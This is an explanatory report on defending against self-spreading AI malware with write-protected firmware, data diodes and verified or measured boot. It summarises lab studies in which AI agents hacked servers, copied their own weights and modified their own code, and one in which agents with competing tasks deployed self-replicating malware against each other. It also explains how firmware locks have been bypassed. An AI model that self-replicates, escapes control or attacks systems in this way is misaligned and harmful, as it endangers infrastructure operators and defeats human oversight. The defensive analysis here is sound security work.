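# Hardware write protection and one-way links as defences against self-spreading AI malware

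## How AI worms spread and what hardware protection means

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another without a person's help. An AI worm uses a language model to choose how to attack each machine. Two research groups demonstrated such worms in laboratories in May and June 2026. That autumn, security agencies in Switzerland, Italy and Britain reported break-ins by AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a command line. The model proposes an action, the tools carry it out and return the result, and this repeats until the task ends or someone stops it.

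Hardware protection is much older than AI worms. The term covers firmware chips that do not execute write commands, switches that lock the program of an industrial controller, network links that carry data one way only, and disks whose contents nobody can alter. A protection is hardware-enforced if a physical circuit, switch or medium enforces it and software on the protected machine cannot override it. Engineers developed these measures against human intruders and conventional malware. A newer question is how well they can keep an AI worm from surviving on a machine or reaching the next one.

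### Persistence and lateral movement

Persistence is an intruder's ability to remain on a machine after a restart, a clean-up or a reinstallation. A program that exists only in working memory disappears when the power goes off. A program that has changed files on the system disk comes back after a restart, but usually not after an administrator wipes the disk and reinstalls the operating system. Firmware is the software in a device's own chips, and it runs before or beneath the operating system. Reinstalling the operating system normally doesn't change the firmware, so an intruder who has altered it can remain after a reinstallation, and even after the disk is replaced.

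Lateral movement is spreading from one compromised machine to others in the same organisation. A worm needs lateral movement by definition, but it can do without persistence as long as its copies on other machines keep reinfecting the ones that restart. Preventing persistence therefore doesn't necessarily prevent lateral movement, or the reverse.

Hardware write protection and one-way links matter most in operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), at the bottom of an OT network, are industrial computers that run pumps, valves, breakers or machines. Attackers have already targeted Siemens PLCs with AI-generated scripts. A PLC is far too small to run a language model, so an AI worm would have to reach it from a larger machine nearby.

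### Fixed and generated attack code

Conventional worms carry their attacks with them. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Later that year, NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. Both exploited a flaw whose patch had been available for months. Some worms carry several attacks, but the author chooses them in advance, so defenders can stop the spread by patching the flaws they exploit.

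In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) contrast the "encoded logic" of prewritten attacks with "generated logic". In their AI worm, a language model examines each target, works out an attack for it and revises the attack if it fails. Fixing one weakness therefore blocks only one of the worm's possible routes. The difference is greatest for weaknesses that have no catalogue number, such as default passwords, careless permissions or a badly configured web server. These vary from machine to machine, so a prewritten attack tends to miss them.

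AI can also strengthen older kinds of worms by helping people write the attack code. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* models a case in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, and estimates that this could plausibly add billions of dollars a year in damage from data-destroying worms. In a 2025 pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and forecasters gave a median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026, and it roughly tripled when they assumed that this capability was widely available. Because the survey was a pilot and the answers depend on the assumed capability, the figures are better evidence that the risk would rise than of how much it would rise.

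The change in attack code matters less for hardware protection than for patching. A patch fixes a particular flaw. The contents of a chip that cannot execute write commands stay the same regardless of which flaw let the intruder in, or whether a person, a script or a language model found it.

### The Toronto and Cambridge experiment

Guan and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, with a co-author at Cambridge, released their worm inside a sealed network of 33 virtual machines. The machines ran various versions of Linux and Windows and represented a company's servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time, without human intervention.

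On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 hosts and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations, and the average was about five. (The 73.8 per cent of the network that the paper counts as exploited is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities found; as a share of all 33 hosts it is 70 per cent.)

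Only 44 per cent of single attempts ended in administrator access. Failures were mostly due to faulty attack code, which the model wrote after picking a sensible approach. The worm still spread because each new copy could try again where another had failed. If every host were equally hard to attack and every try independent, at least one of three tries would succeed about 82 per cent of the time. Real hosts vary in difficulty, and about ten of the 33 held out for the whole week. Still, repelling one attack gives little assurance while other copies are running. Guan and colleagues add that surviving copies can retake machines that defenders have cleaned.

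The researchers also set up three extra hosts with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. Given published information about the flaws, the worm gained administrator access in 41 of 67 attempts. A defender who patches monthly would have been exposed to all three flaws for weeks.

However, the worm was slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. It also depended on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic for such models. It used a model that anyone can download and that fits on a single data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Infected machines without a GPU had to send their queries to machines with one. In the main runs, all copies of the worm used a shared pool of GPUs, so the published speeds may overstate how fast it would spread. In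 a separate test with GPUs attached to the captured machines, the worm set up its own model and launched a copy in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts.

AI worms' dependence on GPUs gives defenders a weakness to exploit that conventional worms did not have. A copy on a small device is of little use unless it can exchange messages with a model running elsewhere, and a one-way link would prevent that exchange.

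The test network favoured the worm in other respects. The researchers had planted at least one exploitable weakness on every host. Every machine could reach every other, and the hosts had no antivirus software, active firewall or other detection. Guan and colleagues therefore do not claim that the worm could find rare weak spots in a well-kept network or persist under active monitoring. None of the hosts was a PLC, and the paper reports no attempt to survive in firmware. The experiment is strong evidence that an AI worm can move laterally, but it does not show whether one can achieve deeper kinds of persistence.

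On several occasions the agent modified its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers had assumed that the agent could control anything inside an infected machine, so they placed every containment measure outside, in the software that runs the virtual machines. For the same reason, they did not trust the worm's logs and probed the hosts independently to see which ones it had taken. Hardware protection also places the defence outside what the agent is assumed to control, but in a circuit instead of a more privileged program.

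### Models that copy their own weights

A month earlier, the research organisation Palisade had tested whether a language model could copy itself to another machine. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and a suitable machine can run it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked agents to break into a server, copy the weights and supporting software to it, and start a working replica there.

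Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a freely downloadable model, completed the whole task in 9 of 47 runs (19 per cent), excluding runs in which it refused. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 81 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, but both copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. Opus 4, released less than a year before Opus 4.6, had succeeded in 6 per cent.

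The larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of its runs, but most of those runs then failed during copying or setup.

In the longest demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, exploiting a different weakness each time. This took 2 hours 41 minutes and required one prompt. The researchers then stopped the run, though the last copy was still able to continue.

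The most obvious obstacle to spreading is the size of the model. The weights of the larger Qwen model come to about 119 gigabytes (the model that crossed three continents is smaller). Transferring them takes about 16 minutes on a one-gigabit connection running at full speed, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes outside experts who doubted that this was an immediate threat, partly because transfers of that size would stand out on a monitored company network. Air and colleagues accept that such traffic is visible in principle, but reply that large model transfers are routine wherever people work with AI. They add that the agents used several methods of transfer, including downloads from a public model library, so no single pattern gives them away. Both points can be true, because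 a transfer that goes unnoticed in an AI company's data centre should stand out at a waterworks.

Other limits resemble those of the Toronto and Cambridge network. Each target had one simple weakness, no defensive layers, and login details that real web applications seldom expose. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs.

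That bottleneck may be easing. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at the AI company Anthropic on much cheaper hardware. It uses "AI worm" to mean a program that carries its model's weights with it, or downloads them again from a public source, and runs the model on the machines it has taken over. A model with 9 billion parameters (weights) got itself running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could perform many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the entire sequence in simplified tests. Anthropic had removed some security steps from these tests, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

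Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think worms could run on smart ovens or television boxes soon afterwards. Such worms might take days to double in number, but nobody could stop them by switching off a data centre. Zhou and Freeman present this as a projection, based on partial tests. If it proves right, the shortage of GPUs will protect networks only for months, so defenders should not rely on it.

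Air and colleagues consider worms that criminals or states release deliberately, as well as AI agents that start copying themselves on their own initiative. They note that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a later Anthropic experiment in which agents with competing tasks used self-replicating malware against one another. One advantage of a write-protect switch is that it works the same way whether a person or an AI agent starts the worm.

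### Break-ins by AI agents in autumn 2026

The cases recorded outside the laboratory are AI-directed intrusions. An agent finds a way in and carries out much or all of the attack, but it keeps running where its operator started it and does not install copies of itself on the victims' machines.

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported the first Swiss cases in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a notice published on 24 November 2026. Attackers had used agents that search for vulnerabilities, select tools, evaluate the results and plan the next step. The victims included operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors, and the agents had succeeded in every case then known. Two days later the centre's director, Florian Schütz, gave different numbers in a broadcast interview. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached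 Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), he counted five attacks, four of them successful; three had targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded. Nobody reported a major disruption. The agency has not explained why the count changed.

In the same week, Italy's national incident response team, CSIRT Italia, described larger attacks. The Hacker News reports that in campaigns the team observed directly, autonomous agents working in parallel broke into a large number of systems within a few hours, combining software flaws with misconfigurations and stolen passwords. Of the three agencies' accounts, this one comes closest to describing a worm. But many simultaneous break-ins can come from one central operation, in which case blocking that operation ends the campaign. Blocking a single source doesn't stop a worm, because every infected machine becomes a new source.

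In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some incidents took internet-facing services offline, and others gave attackers a foothold for further activity by agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's remark that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The changes were in speed, persistence of effort and cost.

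Neither the Swiss notice nor the press accounts of the Italian and British statements mention an agent that copied itself to a victim's machine. On the public record, therefore, AI has replicated itself only in the laboratory, although AI-directed intrusions into infrastructure operators have happened. Laboratory results differ on whether breaking in or copying is harder. In the tests by Air and colleagues, installing the model was harder than breaking in. The larger Qwen model took control of the target in 64 per cent of its runs but produced a working replica in only 19 per cent. In the Toronto and Cambridge runs, breaking in was harder, with 44 per cent of attempts to exploit a host succeeding and the worm then copying itself to 88 per cent of the hosts it had taken. However, that worm had purpose-built copying tools and, in the main runs, did not have to install a model.

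A write-protected chip helps only once an intruder is inside a system. The agents described in the agencies' reports got in through guessable passwords, unpatched software and missing authentication. Constantin (2026), in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, reports Schütz's point that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. The Swiss agency therefore advises ordinary precautions: exposing fewer systems to the internet, requiring a second factor at login, and installing critical updates on exposed systems within 24 hours.

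### Three strengths of protection

Manufacturers call very different kinds of storage "protected". A useful way to compare them is to ask what else would have to happen before an intruder with full control of the operating system could change the contents.

**Storage that cannot be written.** The contents of some memory chips are fixed at the factory. Other chips are rewritable but have a jumper or switch that physically disables writing, and a finalised write-once disc cannot take new data. An agent's write commands cannot change the contents of such storage, but the owner's own updates fail too. A flaw in the protected software therefore remains until someone visits the machine to repair it.

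**Storage that can be written only with a signature or physical presence.** The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from each update, and the device installs the update only if the signature is valid. This is the usual arrangement because it allows remote maintenance. It is weaker, though, because it depends on error-free checking code and on the key staying secret. The device must also block downgrades, since an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

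Physical presence means that a person has to press a button, turn a key or move a jumper before a change goes through. A remote agent cannot do this itself, though it may be able to persuade someone to do it. The strength of the protection depends largely on how the switch is wired. A switch that interrupts the write circuit enforces the protection in hardware for as long as it stays in the safe position. If the switch only sends a signal for software to check, an intruder who controls that software can make it ignore the signal.

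**Changes that are allowed but detected.** Here the intruder can alter the software, but the machine records a cryptographic hash of what it loads at start-up, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software does. Another computer then compares the record with the expected values, for the same reason that Guan and colleagues did not rely on the worm's own logs. Detection alone prevents nothing, so its value depends on how quickly someone checks and acts. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes for each replication, so a daily check would leave time for a chain of 24 to 48 successive copies if suitable targets were available. They cite a median detection time of ten days in companies.

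A data diode is a network device physically built to pass data in only one direction. It falls outside this scale because it protects a network path rather than stored data. The table shows how the main measures apply at each stage of a worm's life: entry, persistence, lateral movement and return after a clean-up.

| Measure | Kind of protection | Stage it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Write-protected firmware | Cannot be written while the protection is on | Persistence beneath the operating system |
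| Verified boot (each start-up stage runs only with a valid signature) | Signature required | Persistence in start-up software |
| Measured boot with remote attestation (another machine checks a signed record of the start-up) | Changes allowed but detected | Discovery of persistence after a restart |
| Physical switch on a PLC | Physical presence required | Changes to the controller's program |
| Data diode | One-way path | Entry and lateral movement against the permitted direction; two-way contact with a model elsewhere |
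| Read-only system disk | Cannot be written | Persistence on the system disk |
| Unalterable backup | Cannot be altered once written | Recovery after damage |

Only the data diode helps keep a worm out, and only on the link where it is installed. None of the measures fixes the flaw that let the worm in, so a machine restarted from clean storage can be infected again within minutes if an active copy of the worm can still reach it. The storage measures also protect only the storage they are attached to, and a worm may be stored elsewhere, such as in the memory files that an AI assistant reads each time it starts.

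## Write-protected firmware

A personal computer or server starts from firmware in a flash memory chip on its motherboard, separate from the disk. The older kind of firmware is the BIOS (Basic Input/Output System), and its successor is UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface), though many people still call both "BIOS". According to Microsoft, the chip commonly holds the boot program, corrections to the processor's internal code, and the software of Intel's Management Engine, a small extra computer for remote administration.

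Manufacturers store firmware on rewritable chips so they can correct faults in it. A technician can rewrite the chip with an attached programming device, and the machine's own update routine can install a new version. A program with full control of the operating system can also send write commands through the chipset, the circuitry that connects the processor to the rest of the machine, unless a lock blocks them. A remote intruder has to use the chipset or deceive the update routine.

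### Four kinds of lock

The strongest write protection is memory that nobody can rewrite, so that even someone with the machine in their hands would have to replace the chip. Read-only memory (ROM) gets its contents at the factory. One-time fuses are tiny links on a chip that the manufacturer sets once and can never reset. Designers use both for the root of trust, which is the first component in a chain of checks and the one the machine trusts without checking. MITRE's *CWE-1326*, an entry in a public catalogue of design weaknesses, explains that the keys must be as permanent as the code. If the start-up code is in ROM but the key it relies on is in ordinary flash memory, an intruder can replace the key.

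On PCs, the fuses usually hold a fingerprint of the manufacturer's key. Intel Boot Guard and AMD Platform Secure Boot use it to check the first part of the firmware at every start. They prevent the machine from running altered contents, though they don't prevent writes to the flash chip. Because the fuses are permanent, a manufacturer whose signing key leaks cannot change them in machines it has already sold. Pagani (2025), a researcher at the firmware security company Binarly, lists leaked keys and their effect on Boot Guard among the field's recurring failures.

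The flash chip has its own lock, made up of a write-protect pin and a set of registers (small stores for settings) that define which address ranges are read-only. MrChromebox.tech's *Firmware Write Protection on ChromeOS Devices* explains that the pin protects the registers, which in turn protect the data. An active pin is therefore useless if the manufacturer never defined a range. If a jumper, switch or screw controls the pin, only a person who opens the case can lift the lock. If another chip controls the pin, the protection depends on what that chip accepts as permission to lift it.

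PC makers have mostly relied on locks in the chipset. In *Defeating Signed BIOS Enforcement*, Kallenberg, Butterworth and colleagues explain that Intel's chipsets have several registers that can block writes to the flash chip, but the BIOS must set them correctly each time the machine powers on. If it doesn't, a program with full control of the operating system can rewrite the firmware. An intruder doesn't need to be physically present to get past these locks. The firmware runs before they take effect, so someone who exploits a flaw in it may be able to leave them open.

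One of Intel's earlier locks also had a timing flaw that allowed writes to the chip while the lock was on. *LoJax* (2018), an analysis of a firmware implant by the security company ESET, notes that Intel fixed this with another lock in a chipset family introduced around 2008. The firmware has to switch on that lock too.

Signed updates restrict what the update routine accepts. *UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025) describes the standard form, in which the manufacturer signs a package called a capsule and the machine validates it before installation. Anyone who holds the signing key can get firmware past this check remotely, and so can anyone who finds an error in the validation code. Attackers can also exploit downgrades if the processor does not block them. On AMD machines, the manufacturer controls downgrade protection and the user cannot change it directly, according to the *Host Security ID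 Specification* of fwupd, a firmware updating tool for Linux.

Signed updates also depend on the chip and chipset locks, because a program that can write directly to the flash chip can bypass the update routine and its signature checks.

### Write protection on Chromebooks

Google's Chromebooks are mass-market computers with a firmware lock that requires physical action to remove. Part of the flash chip is read-only from the day the device ships. The code in it runs first, checks the next program before starting it, and begins recovery if the check fails. The rest of the firmware remains rewritable. According to *Write protection*, part of Google's developer documentation at The Chromium Projects, even an intruder with direct write access to all the hardware could not change the read-only part from the main processor, because the flash chip rejects the command.

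On Chromebook models up to 2016, a jumper, switch or screw inside the case kept the write-protect pin active. From 2017, a Google security chip controlled the pin, and on most early models with this chip, disconnecting the battery from the motherboard turns off the protection. According to MrChromebox.tech, an independent site for people who replace Chromebook firmware, the security chip in most models since 2023 also checks the read-only firmware and the settings of its protected range at every start, and the main processor stays off if either has changed.

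Owners can still unlock these newer machines. The Chromium Projects' *Read-only firmware unlock on 2023+ devices* tells them to press the power button each time a prompt appears, for up to five minutes, or to open the case and disconnect the battery first. It is harder to trick a user into five minutes of prompted presses than into a single click.

Replacing the screw with a security chip has made the lock depend on software again. Google writes the chip's firmware, and a serious fault in it could let a program release the write-protect pin. The newer models also detect tampering by someone who briefly had the device, but against a purely remote intruder the screw was simpler and had less that could go wrong.

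### What firmware implants have survived

In 2018 ESET reported LoJax, the first UEFI implant found on a victim's computer, and attributed it with high confidence to Sednit, an espionage group also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear. Its targets were mostly government bodies in the Balkans and in central and eastern Europe, and ESET confirmed at least one machine with an altered flash chip. LoJax could survive reinstalling Windows and replacing the hard drive. Removing it required rewriting the flash chip or replacing the motherboard.

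The attackers' tool for writing to the flash chip would have failed on a properly configured modern system, so ESET concluded that either the firmware had not set the chipset's write locks properly or the machine was older than Intel's improved chipset. Intel Boot Guard, available since 2013, would not have blocked the write, but it would have stopped the machine from starting afterwards. Secure Boot would not have helped, because it checks the signatures of later boot stages and takes the contents of the flash chip as its root of trust.

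*A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) also reports that MosaicRegressor, another espionage toolkit, can survive reinstallation and disk replacement on misconfigured systems. According to *UEFI Memory Forensics*, MoonBounce was likewise stored in the flash chip. Its discoverers could not determine how the attackers wrote it there, so it is unclear which lock was missing.

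Few firmware implants have been publicly documented. MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019), a catalogue entry revised in May 2026, gives only three examples: LoJax, the older Mebromi, and an implant developed by the surveillance company Hacking Team. It omits MosaicRegressor and MoonBounce. Other implants may have gone unnoticed because most security software has difficulty inspecting the flash chip. Still, ESET thought that even Sednit had rarely used LoJax compared with its other tools.

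One reason may be the work involved, since ESET found that the LoJax writing tool was customised for a particular firmware image and could not easily be reused on other machines. However, Kovah and Kallenberg argued in *How Many Million BIOSes Would you Like to Infect?* (2015) that manufacturers share so much UEFI code that infection can be automatic and reliable. Both findings can be true, because developers building a tool for one espionage operation may not make it as general as they could.

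An AI worm could make such customisation easier. But the Toronto and Cambridge worm relied on trial and error, which is poorly suited to firmware. A faulty write to the flash chip can leave the machine unable to start, so the worm cannot try again and loses a host. This risk would count against attacking firmware if the worm is meant to spread, but not if it is meant to destroy machines.

### Why a language model does not fit

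Flash chips are tiny compared with language models. One Chromebook owner's firmware backup, mentioned in the forum post *ASUS CM3401 Chromebook Plus / FrostFlow UEFI Unbootable*, was 16 megabytes. The weights of the larger Qwen model in Palisade's replication tests take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 7,400 times as much. A model with 9 billion parameters, about the smallest that has got itself running on new hardware in published tests, still needs some 4.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight, about 280 times the size of the backup. The computer's own firmware also already occupies much of the chip.

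The model itself cannot fit in the flash chip, so it has to be on a disk, in working memory or on another machine. The chip can, however, hold a small program that brings the rest back. LoJax worked this way. Each time the computer started, the implant put a small agent back on the Windows disk. That agent could download further components, although ESET never saw it do so.

Wiping the disk therefore removes the model even if an implant remains in the firmware. To restore the agent, the implant must download gigabytes of weights or contact a model elsewhere, and both need a network connection that defenders can monitor or block. Write protection on the flash chip also prevents malware from storing an implant there. A destructive implant, however, needs no model once it is in place, so removing the model does not disable it.

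### How often the locks are missing

The largest published count of vulnerable computers comes from a press report from about 2014, eTeknix's *BIOS Vulnerability Still Roaming Wild despite Warnings*. It says that researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, put sensors on about 10,000 computers and found that 55 per cent had a vulnerable start-up process. The true share was probably higher, because the checks followed older Intel guidelines that missed some weaknesses. The report does not describe how MITRE chose the computers, so the figure cannot be applied to all PCs of the time, let alone to those in use today.

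Later evidence describes particular faults and gives no overall rate. In July 2015, the CERT Coordination Center warned in *BIOS implementations fail to properly set UEFI write protections* that several manufacturers' firmware, including firmware on certain Dell computers, did not restore the chipset locks when the computer woke from sleep. An intruder could then replace the BIOS with any version they chose. The fault was in the firmware, so the fix was a firmware update.

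*UEFI virtual machine firmware hardening through snapshots and attack surface reduction* (2021) lists misconfigured flash locks and unauthenticated updates among the common problems of PCs on the market. A researcher writing for the security company Eclypsium found write protections missing on several personal machines. Eclypsium's *Firmware Security Realizations Part 3 SPI Write Protections* attributes such gaps to the number of separate settings, which manufacturers often mix up.

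Fuse-based checks have had the same difficulty. In February 2024, IOActive's *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* reported that several major manufacturers had failed to configure AMD's check properly. Acer replied that the check was optional on the laptop in question and that it did not consider the omission a vulnerability. Lenovo said that it had made the check standard on its consumer laptops in 2022 and had not designed earlier ones with it. Both replies appear in the online post *How do these security processors verify the firmware integrity?*. The LoJax case is a reason to doubt Acer's position that other signature checks already protect the machine, because those checks are of little use once an intruder can write to the chip directly.

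Buyers can now check some of a PC's firmware protections themselves instead of relying on the manufacturer's claims. *The Future of Platform Security Measurement in Linux* (Pijanowski, 2025) describes a security rating that the updating tool fwupd calculates for a PC. Level 1 requires, among other things, write protection on the flash chip, and level 2 requires firmware verification anchored in fuses. The specification is incomplete, and on some machines the tool reports Boot Guard as missing when it works. The tool also runs inside the operating system, so its results are most useful before an intruder compromises the machine.

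Flaws in a manufacturer's firmware locks often remain on machines after a fix exists. Kovah and Kallenberg wrote in 2015 that almost no organisation managed BIOS patches, so nearly every machine had at least one exploitable flaw that was already public. Many administrators feared that a failed update would ruin the machine, but The Register (2015) quotes the two researchers as saying they had overseen updates to thousands of BIOSes "with not a single failure". Patching may have improved since then, but an AI agent could use published advisories to attack machines that remain unpatched.

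### The requirements of NIST SP 800-193

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) describes what well-protected firmware should do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the final version of this draft as Special Publication 800-193 in May 2018. The guidelines are voluntary for private organisations. They group the requirements under protection, detection and recovery, and a device may implement one or more of these.

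For protection, the 2017 draft allows firmware to be changed only through signed updates, unless someone physically present authorises the change. The locks that enforce this must always be on, or come on before any code outside the trusted update chain runs. Software on the main processor must not be able to bypass them. The device should also refuse unauthorised downgrades to versions with known weaknesses.

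The draft does not accept a command from a remote console as proof of physical presence, nor any confirmation that malware on the machine could imitate. Regenscheid considers a dedicated button or jumper a relatively direct solution. If the confirmation has to pass through a keyboard or screen, the whole path from the person to the protected device must be safe from malware, which is much harder to build. These mechanisms suit only sites with good physical security, because people with access to the machine can misuse them.

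Detection means checking the firmware's signature or hash at start-up, before the firmware runs. The component that does this must remain trustworthy even if an attack on the firmware succeeds. If it finds a change, it must be able to start a recovery, and it should record the event and notify someone.

To recover, the device needs an authentic copy of its firmware, either from protected local storage or from another source, and must verify the copy before installing it. Fully automatic recovery is faster when an attack hits many machines at once, but it can restore the version that the attacker exploited, which Regenscheid warns may lead to a cycle of attack and recovery. If a worm is still active on the network, the cycle could repeat as fast as the machine restarts. Overwriting the firmware can also destroy evidence, so the draft recommends that designers preserve a record of the attacked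 version where practical.

A PC needs several features to protect its firmware, detect changes to it and restore it. *Signed Recovery*, part of a guide to UEFI development, attributes protection to signed updates and Intel BIOS Guard, detection to Boot Guard and further checks of the boot code, and restoration to a signed recovery routine. A machine with only Boot Guard would reject an altered BIOS and then stay off. On a pump controller's workstation, that may be better than running hostile code, but it still lets an attacker cause an outage.

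### Firmware outside the main processor

A lock on the motherboard's flash chip leaves much of the computer unprotected. Regenscheid writes that some systems contain tens or even hundreds of small processors with programmable firmware, including those in drives, network cards, graphics cards, power supplies and fans. Some keep their firmware in the main flash chip, but others have their own storage, and each of these needs its own protection.

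The risks differ by device. Altered network-card firmware could copy data out of the machine or interfere with traffic passing through it. A drive's firmware handles everything the computer reads from or writes to it, so altered firmware could tamper with a fresh installation as well as the old one. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky described tools used by an espionage group named Equation that reprogrammed hard drives and survived reformatting. Attackers can also destroy firmware, as when they damaged industrial controllers in Poland's energy sector.

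Servers have another weak point, the baseboard management controller, which is a small separate computer that lets administrators control the machine even when no operating system is running. An intruder in the controller can remain after the main system is reinstalled and may have its own network connection. The data-centre servers with large GPUs that AI worms have so far needed most usually have such a controller.

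NIST extended its guidelines beyond the BIOS to other devices because their firmware had received less attention. A component too simple to protect itself may rely on another to check or restore its firmware if the two communicate securely. Buyers should ask what a manufacturer means by "protected". LVFS, a service that distributes firmware updates for Linux machines, does not count a checksum as a signature. A checksum reveals an accidental error, but anyone who changes the firmware can calculate a new one.

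### Flaws in unchangeable code

An intruder cannot alter firmware stored in ROM, but the manufacturer cannot correct it either. In September 2019 a researcher using the name axi0mX published checkm8, which exploits a memory-handling error in the USB code of Apple's boot ROM. The flaw affected iPhones from the 4S to the X, along with other products using the same generations of chips. A person holding the device could connect it to a computer and run unauthorised code during start-up. Apple could not repair devices it had already sold, because the faulty code was in read-only memory. Later chips do not have the flaw, so the only complete remedy was a newer device.

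The same permanence limited the damage. An attacker could exploit the boot ROM but not rewrite it, and a restart removed the unauthorised code from memory. The attack also needed a cable and someone to put the device into a special mode, so an agent working only over a network could not carry it out. A comparable flaw would be far more serious in unchangeable code that processes data from the network, since a worm could exploit it again after every restart and no update could fix it.

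NIST and MITRE treat this trade-off somewhat differently. In its draft, NIST asks manufacturers to weigh the strong protection of ROM against the inability to fix faults, and requires that the write protection of such memory be unmodifiable. MITRE recommends a root of trust that nobody can rewrite, but adds that components such as ROM should support authenticated patches. A chip that accepts such patches again depends on a signature check and a secret key, so it loses part of the protection that made ROM attractive.

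Chromebooks avoid most of the conflict between write protection and updates by keeping the read-only firmware small and leaving the rest updatable. Less read-only code means fewer faults that can't be patched remotely, and someone has to open the device in person only if one of those faults matters. This design suits equipment at unstaffed sites particularly well if the read-only code only checks and starts the next stage and never handles data from the network.

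## Verified boot, measured boot and remote attestation

A computer starts in stages, each loading the next. Verified boot blocks any stage that lacks a valid signature. Measured boot only records what runs, and another machine can then check the record through remote attestation. These methods protect start-up software that is too large, or changes too often, to be stored in read-only memory.

### One start-up from power-on to Linux

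On a Linux server that uses both verified and measured boot, startup begins with the root of trust. Code from the processor's manufacturer checks the first part of the firmware against the key fingerprint in the fuses. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs, prepares the memory and devices, and looks for a boot loader, the program that loads the operating system.

The next check is Secure Boot, the form of verified boot defined in the UEFI standard. The firmware keeps a list of accepted certificates and programs and a list of rejected ones. It starts a boot loader only if the accepted list covers it and the rejected list does not. Changing either list requires a signature made with a key exchange key, and replacing that key requires one made with the PC manufacturer's platform key.

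On a Windows PC, the firmware starts the Windows Boot Manager, which checks and loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux needs an extra step because most PCs come with Microsoft's certificates but not those of each Linux vendor. Microsoft explains that vendors install a small program called a shim, which carries a signature the firmware accepts. The shim checks GRUB2, the usual Linux boot loader, and GRUB2 checks the kernel.

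Measured boot runs alongside these checks. Before a boot stage hands over control, it hashes the next stage and sends the hash to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a protected component that stores boot measurements and signs reports of them. A TPM can be a separate chip or part of the processor.

If an intruder replaces GRUB2 with an altered copy, verified boot stops the server because the shim finds no valid signature. With measured boot alone, the shim records the copy's unfamiliar hash in the TPM and then runs the copy. The intruder's code then controls the machine, but it cannot remove the record because the hash reached the TPM before the code ran.

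### How the TPM combines measurements

A TPM keeps its measurements in registers that return to a fixed value, usually zero, when the machine restarts. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record start-up. It can only submit a measurement, which the TPM combines with what is already there:

**new value = H(old value joined to the new measurement)**

H is a cryptographic hash function, today usually SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. In a toy version of the rule, every value is a two-digit number, and H writes the two numbers side by side, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00. If the firmware's measurement is 12, the register becomes 12, the remainder of 0012. If the boot loader's measurement is 34, the register then becomes 70, the remainder of 1234. The table compares this start-up with one in which an intruder has altered the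 boot loader, changing its measurement to 35.

| Stage | Measurement, clean | Register, clean | Measurement, altered | Register, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Boot loader | 34 | 70 | 35 | 71 |
| Kernel | 56 | 72 | 56 | 75 |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but the final value is 75 instead of 72. The final value also depends on the order of the measurements. If the boot loader came before the firmware, the same three clean measurements would end at 10.

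The toy function is easy to cheat, because an intruder who had altered the boot loader could submit 53 in place of the kernel's measurement and bring the register back to 72. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a value with SHA-256, so an intruder who gains control late in start-up can add entries but cannot return the register to its clean value.

### Remote attestation step by step

The final value shows that something changed but not which stage it was. The computer therefore also keeps a log of every measurement in ordinary memory. An intruder can edit the log, but the edited version will no longer produce the value in the TPM. A check uses both:

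1. The verifier, a separate machine, sends a random number that it has not used before.
2. The TPM signs its register values together with that number, using a key that does not leave the TPM.
3. The computer returns the signed report and the log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares the entries with reference values, the hashes of software that the organisation has approved.
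5. If everything matches, the verifier admits the computer to the network or releases a key that it needs. If not, it isolates the computer or alerts someone.

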